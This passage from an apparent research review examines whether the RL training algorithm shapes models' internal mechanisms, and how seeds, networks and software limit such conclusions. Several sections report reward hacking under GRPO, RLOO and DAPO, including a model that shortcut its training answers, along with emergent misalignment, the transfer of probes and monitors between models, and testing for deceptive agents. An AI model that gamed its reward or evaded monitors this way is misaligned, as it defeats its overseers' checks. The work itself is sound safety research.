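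Gupta and colleagues then followed two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, through the stages of post-training. The final RL stage, which came after DPO, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests. In one model from each family, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the DPO and RL checkpoints. For cues that suggested an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. RL seems to have adjusted how strongly the models use a circuit that formed during pretraining.

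This doesn't show that RL makes models more suggestible than DPO does. The RL checkpoint had also been trained with DPO, and the two stages differed in their data and rewards. To compare the algorithms, researchers would have to train two copies of the same earlier checkpoint, one with RL and one with DPO. The rest of the training recipe also matters. Meta's own chat model and Tulu-3-8B start from the same pretrained network, but cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model.

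Another way to look for shared mechanisms is to compare which weights the algorithms change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a DPO model with one trained by an RL method called PRIME. Of the weights that changed in one model, 59.1% also changed in the other, and the overlap in the opposite direction was 33.2%. But the models also differed in seed and data. Changing only the data gave overlaps of 26.7% and 67.1%, so the effect of the algorithm cannot be isolated.

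Overlap between the weights that training changes may not be a good measure of whether two models learned the same thing. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes 20 RL runs that could each change only a random 1% of the weights. Nearly all of them matched or beat ordinary training, although any two had almost no trainable weights in common. Models can therefore reach the same performance by changing different weights, and they may still be adjusting the same circuit.

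### Values that a model encodes but does not use

Even if two algorithms produced the same representations, the models could use them differently. *Represented but Not Used* examines whether three language models act on what they represent. The tasks were the grid maze and buying suitable products on a simulated shopping site. The paper uses linear probes to estimate the relative value of the available actions from the models' activations, then compares the action the probes rated highest with the one the model chose.

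| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid maze | 34–58% of states | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shopping | 40–44% of states | 8–13% |

They call this value-policy dissociation. It resembles the split between an actor and a critic, but within a single network that has no separate critic. In the maze, however, the probes were trained on 1,200 maps labelled with the correct distances. The probes may have computed some of the values from the model's encoding of the map, in which case the model held the information needed to compute those values but not the values themselves.

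Pushing the activations along the direction a probe had found did little to change the model's choices. The researchers had more success when they measured how activations normally change as one action becomes more valuable than another, and added that change. This raised the smallest model's success rate in the maze from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452. The best direction for reading a value is therefore not necessarily the best one for controlling behaviour, which is a problem for comparisons of algorithms that rely only on probes.

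These models were frozen, so the study doesn't compare training methods. But it would be useful to measure the gap before and after training with PPO, GRPO and DPO. An algorithm could improve a model's decisions by teaching it to use values it already encodes, and a probe for those values might then show no change.

### Reward hacking

Most people who worry about the choice of algorithm care more about whether it makes a model misbehave than about how it affects features. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept both pictures and text, with a deliberately bad reward. Even on harmless questions, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and every other response earned −1.

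The table shows the share of responses that a judge classified as reward hacking.

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

Yao and colleagues give only a range across model sizes for GRPO and RLOO. DAPO was about as bad as RLOO in the smallest model but slightly better than GRPO in the larger one, so a ranking of algorithms from a small model may not hold for a bigger one.

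Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable, because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. For example, if one answer in a group of four contains the magic phrase, RLOO gives it a weight of 6 and GRPO gives it 1.73. But larger weights can act much like a higher learning rate, depending on the optimizer. All three algorithms have the same incentive to refuse everything, but in the smallest model RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. GRPO may look safer partly because it had not yet learned the trick as thoroughly. Comparing checkpoints with the same reward would distinguish resistance to hacking from slow learning.

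The choice of reward can matter about as much as the choice of algorithm. In a separate experiment with more realistic rewards, Yao and colleagues added a check of the answer to a reward that had scored only the form of the response, and hacking in the smallest model fell from 42.6% to 25.5%.

These results concern outputs, so they don't show whether the models hacked in different ways internally. One of Du and colleagues' runs shows why this matters. The model learned a shortcut for its training problems without losing the ability to solve others. On the training problems, it learned to give only the answer, and its typical response shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. On other maths problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features remained active.

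The effect of the training algorithm is harder to determine for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the model behaves worse in situations that it represents as closer to the training examples. But all of the training was supervised, and the paper leaves RL to future work. RL could give a different result even with the same prompts, because the model would learn from its own answers, which may be closer to its usual behaviour than examples written by someone else.

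## How far a finding from one training recipe can be carried

If researchers find a planning mechanism inside an agent trained with the IMPALA algorithm, they could conclude that model-free training can produce planning, that this recipe usually does, or that most recipes do. These claims need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
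|---|---|---|
| The mechanism can arise | One agent, with interventions that show the mechanism affects its behaviour | An error in the analysis |
| It usually arises under this recipe | Many seeds of the recipe, all examined in the same way | Seeds that perform as well without it |
| It arises across recipes | Several seeds of several recipes, or an argument that doesn't depend on the recipe | A recipe that performs as well without it |

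### What five seeds can show

If a recipe produces the mechanism with probability $p$, five independent runs will all have it with probability $p^5$. This equals 0.05 when

$$p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55.$$

If all five seeds trained with a recipe develop a mechanism, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate at which the recipe produces it is 55%, because a lower rate would give five out of five less than one time in 20. If one of the five seeds lacks the mechanism, the bound falls to 34%. The bound rises to 81% with 14 out of 14 seeds and to 95% with 59 out of 59.

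The Sokoban planning mechanism is close to this example, since Taufeeque and colleagues found it in one network and then in four others. Strictly, only the other four test the claim, because the researchers used the first to work out what to look for. Finding the mechanism in all four gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of 47% on the share of such networks that have it.

Even if a thousand more IMPALA seeds let us estimate the rate under IMPALA precisely, the rate under DQN could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%. We can't calculate a similar bound over recipes either, because researchers pick recipes that are popular and work well rather than drawing them at random.

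Small samples are equally weak evidence that something doesn't arise. If none of five seeds has a mechanism, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, for example, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on geometric facts, such as the distance between two cities, and varied only the seed. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task with cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed cities from different parts. The networks' losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

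Only 15 of the 278 networks scored 30% or more. A researcher who trained five would have had a 76% chance of seeing none of these and could have concluded that the recipe never generalises well. The difference between good and poor networks was in their representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor networks to reproduce a good network's activations, the poor networks' accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce its outputs instead left their accuracy at about 7%. The seed can matter this much in networks trained to predict text, but the result doesn't show how much it usually matters in RL.

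### Seeds, settings and software

Comparing two algorithms is harder than estimating a rate for one. Suppose all five PPO agents have a mechanism and only three of five DQN agents do. If the algorithm made no difference, all five PPO agents would still be among the eight agents with the mechanism 22% of the time.

Differences between random seeds can be mistaken for an effect of the RL algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on a simulated running robot. The runs differed only in their seeds, yet when they were split into two groups of five, the two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

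Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how much adding seeds narrows the confidence interval. They trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95% confidence interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three seeds can therefore be luck. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably finding the best algorithm on a task can take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

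The same problem occurs when researchers train language models with RL. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. The accuracy reward changed a measure of faithfulness by +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The difference between the two rewards' averages was smaller than the spread among the accuracy-reward runs.

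These are mostly measures of behaviour, but mechanisms can vary too. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) examines how models resolve conflicts between pieces of information in their context, under 25 training set-ups with three seeds each. An intervention gave each model a score from 0 to 1 that indicated which mechanism it used. In 13 of the set-ups the scores differed by more than 0.3 between seeds, and in eight the seeds fell on different sides of the midpoint. Averages over many runs still followed a fairly clear trend, so the training data did affect which mechanism models used, but a single run was not a reliable guide to its set-up.

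The random seed doesn't always matter this much. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the large-scale internal structure of a small language model was very similar across four seeds. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation across seeds for each mechanism they study.

Small changes to the network can also change what it learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle, but they used the circle in different ways. Some added the two angles, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out which slice of the circle it was in, which they call the Pizza algorithm. If numbers wrap around at $p$ and $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the two algorithms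 score a possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ as

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both equal 8. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it a score of 1 for 4 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7, because the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, where all the slices meet. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm need several circles to handle such cases.

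Networks that learned the Clock algorithm and networks that learned the Pizza algorithm both reached 100% accuracy. Which one a network learned depended largely on its width and on how much Zhong and colleagues let it use attention instead of averaging its inputs. At a fixed width, reducing attention past a certain point switched the result from Clock to Pizza. If such a small change to a network can change what it learns, we can tell very little about the effects of RL algorithms by comparing two agents with different networks.

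Whether these are two mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. The same problem will arise when researchers ask whether PPO and IMPALA agents plan in the same way. Two agents might both extend routes from boxes and targets, but with quite different weights. Researchers should decide in advance whether that would count as the same mechanism.

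Even different software implementations of the same algorithm can produce different results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat human performance in half of their runs, and the other two in less than 15%. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, they got the opposite result for two of the three outcomes they tested.

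The cause can be an ordinary implementation detail. In a smaller test of DQN, one library started reducing the exploration rate immediately and another waited, although the listed hyperparameters were the same. Hundal and colleagues measured only scores, but a change in exploration changes the training data, so it could affect representations too. If a study compares DQN from one library with PPO from another, some of the differences it finds might come from the libraries rather than the algorithms.

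### A design that could settle the question

The best way to separate these influences is to train every algorithm with every network, using many seeds for each combination. Suppose we measure how often Sokoban agents follow an edited plan, and get these made-up results:

| | DRC | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA algorithm | 90% | 60% |
| PPO | 85% | 20% |

The full table shows that the algorithm's effect depends on the network. The effect is small for the DRC and large for the residual network, so a conclusion drawn from testing only one of them would be wrong for the other.

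The number of seeds should depend on how much the runs vary. If results have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across seeds, researchers need about 36 seeds per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, and about ten for a difference of 20 points. Pairing the runs can reduce these numbers. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random seeds for the agent and the environment, so that two agents can start from the same sequence of situations. If one seed controls both the agent and the environment, networks of different sizes use different amounts of random numbers before the first level begins, so the sequences can differ.

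Researchers should also compare agents that perform equally well, though equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories went through the same final training until they matched in accuracy. They still disagreed on about 3% of predictions, and their representations remained different. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that agreement between the representations of RL agents from different seeds can depend on the policies they reached. It would therefore help to record both the agents' scores and how often they choose the same action on a shared set of states.

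Matching agents by score can introduce a bias of its own. If only four of 20 DQN agents reach the required score, those four may be unusual, and comparing them with 20 typical PPO agents would be misleading. Researchers should report how many runs failed and also compare all the agents after equal amounts of experience.

Researchers should use the same probes and interventions on every agent, but a method developed on IMPALA agents may miss a PPO agent's version of a mechanism. A method can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to find the circuits that five small language models use to copy text. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but the method was picking different parts of the same mechanism. Connections found with one group of words also worked for the others,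 and even repeated searches with the same group gave different circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished them. A comparison of RL algorithms needs a similar check, which could include agents with a built-in planner and agents trained on a task that requires no planning. If the tests can't distinguish those agents, finding no difference between PPO and DQN is only weak evidence that the two algorithms produce agents that work the same way internally.

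When two algorithms produce different mechanisms, further controls should change one channel at a time, as Halvagal and colleagues did with Deep SARSA(n). Researchers could train DQN with a small and a large replay buffer, or PPO with and without the critic's errors reaching the shared layers. They could also train a DQN-style network on a PPO agent's experience, which would change the target while holding the data fixed. The discount factor, optimizer and treatment of rewards should stay the same throughout.

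### The training is already affordable

Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) have already done something like the training half of this experiment in *PlayTrain*. PlayTrain is a framework in which a language model writes simple video games that RL agents can play at high speed. They used it to make copies of 24 Atari and ProcGen games, then trained agents on each with the IMPALA algorithm and with PPO, using both DQN's standard network and the IMPALA network for each algorithm. Each combination had three seeds and 100 million steps of training.

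These 288 training runs would take about 48 hours in total on one machine with four high-end GPUs, at the reported average speeds. In the same time, researchers could train 18 seeds of each combination on four games.

The table shows average scores for agents with the IMPALA network.

| Game | Random play | IMPALA algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 80.0 | 263.3 | 254.6 |
| Frostbite | 32.5 | 255.0 | 253.3 |
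| Pong | −35.8 | 105.0 | 102.6 |
| Seaquest | 102.5 | 746.7 | 730.4 |
| CoinRun | 4.8 | 108.1 | 11.8 |

The first four games are good candidates for comparing the agents' internals because the scores are close enough. CoinRun is a poor candidate because any internal difference could just reflect the PPO agents' failure to learn the game.

Truong and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the framework's speed, so they measured scores and did not look inside the networks. They also used different optimizers and settings for the two algorithms. IMPALA clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, but PPO did not. IMPALA's discount factor was 0.99 and PPO's was 0.999, so distant rewards counted for much more under PPO. Anyone who probed these agents would therefore be comparing settings as well as algorithms.

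The bigger limitation is that both algorithms are actor-critic methods. The theory and the labyrinth experiments suggest that the largest differences are between actor-critic and value-based methods, so the experiment needs a value-based method such as DQN. Replay makes such methods slower to train, but still practical. Tomilin and colleagues found that soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns action values from a replay buffer, trained about a third as fast as PPO on one of their tasks. A run of 500 million steps took 41 minutes.

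Analysing the agents takes the most work. Nobody could inspect hundreds of agents channel by channel, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their first network, but automatic labelling like theirs makes a larger study realistic.

### Reusing probes and monitors

A practical question for AI safety is whether a probe that detects something worrying in one model will work on the next. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

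The direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test. A representation can therefore change measurably without breaking a probe. On a second test, the probes still wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't.

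Tsatsos left out models trained only with RL because the available ones had barely changed from their base models. Their activations pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. A probe should still work after such light training, but this doesn't hold for RL in general. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a case in which RL that wasn't aimed at a truth probe reduced the probe's average AUC on unfamiliar material to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

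Whether a finding carries over seems to depend more on a shared base model than on the training algorithm. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, in which a detector generalised between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Agents trained from scratch don't share a base. Their units are in arbitrary order, so we shouldn't expect a probe's weights to work on an agent from another seed, let alone another algorithm. Researchers can reuse the procedure for training the probe, but they have to fit the probe again for each agent.

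A company that retrains a model from scratch with the same recipe should therefore refit and retest its monitors. Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs does not remove this need. In Yang and Park's work, poor networks learned to match a good network's outputs more closely without acquiring its representation.

### What toy demonstrations can support

The Sokoban agents show that a model-free algorithm can produce an agent that plans, so a safety case that ruled out planning because the algorithm was model-free would now need another argument. But they don't show that a language model trained with PPO plans. That model has a different network, task, starting point and algorithm, so researchers would need to test it directly.

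Theory can sometimes replace experiments on many recipes. For example, the argument that a substitute goal can earn almost full reward doesn't depend on the algorithm, so it shows without an experiment that goal misgeneralisation is possible in DQN too. Experiments are still needed to measure how often DQN agents learn the wrong goal.

One deceptive agent is enough to show that a training recipe can produce deception, but showing that it rarely does takes many runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs produce a deceptive agent, researchers would need 299 runs without one. They can train that many maze agents but not that many of the largest language models, so developers have to test each finished model instead of relying on how earlier models trained with the same recipe turned out.

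### Choosing an algorithm for safety

The case for making AI systems safer by choosing the right RL algorithm is strongest where theory links a specific property to the update rule. For example, Q-learning agents are indifferent to interruptions, but they are also indifferent to damage that they should avoid. Empirical rankings of algorithms are less reliable. Language models trained with DAPO hacked their reward more than those trained with GRPO at one model size, and slightly less at another.

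Tomilin and colleagues' experiments on safe RL also support this. Agents had to complete tasks while keeping unsafe behavior, such as collisions or speeding, below a limit. None of the seven safe-RL methods was best across all the tasks. In a separate comparison on four tasks, ordinary SAC exceeded the limit on all of them, including one where ordinary PPO stayed within it. When the researchers added the limit to SAC's objective, SAC stayed within it on all four, so changing the objective mattered more than switching algorithms.

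For now, I'd treat the choice of algorithm as one setting among many that could affect safety. Developers should repeat their safety tests after changing the algorithm, the reward or the base model.

### The case for studying one recipe in depth

Studies of a single training recipe are still worth doing, because a broad comparison is only useful if researchers know what to measure. Nobody could have looked for route-extending kernels across several algorithms before Taufeeque and colleagues found them in one network, and a broad study that measured only scores would not have revealed them. Their work gives researchers specific predictions to test on a PPO or DQN agent.

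Methods also carry over better than findings. Bush and colleagues developed their probes and plan edits on one kind of DRC, then used them on other networks with only modest changes. Even if every other recipe produced a different mechanism, these tools would help researchers show that it was different.

Developers of language models mostly use PPO, GRPO and their close relatives, and a developer that uses one of them doesn't need to know what DQN would have done. A thorough study of its own recipe, with the same code, base model and kind of reward, is often more useful to it than a shallow survey of ten algorithms. A study that matches only the name of the algorithm may not apply, because two implementations of PPO can produce very different agents.
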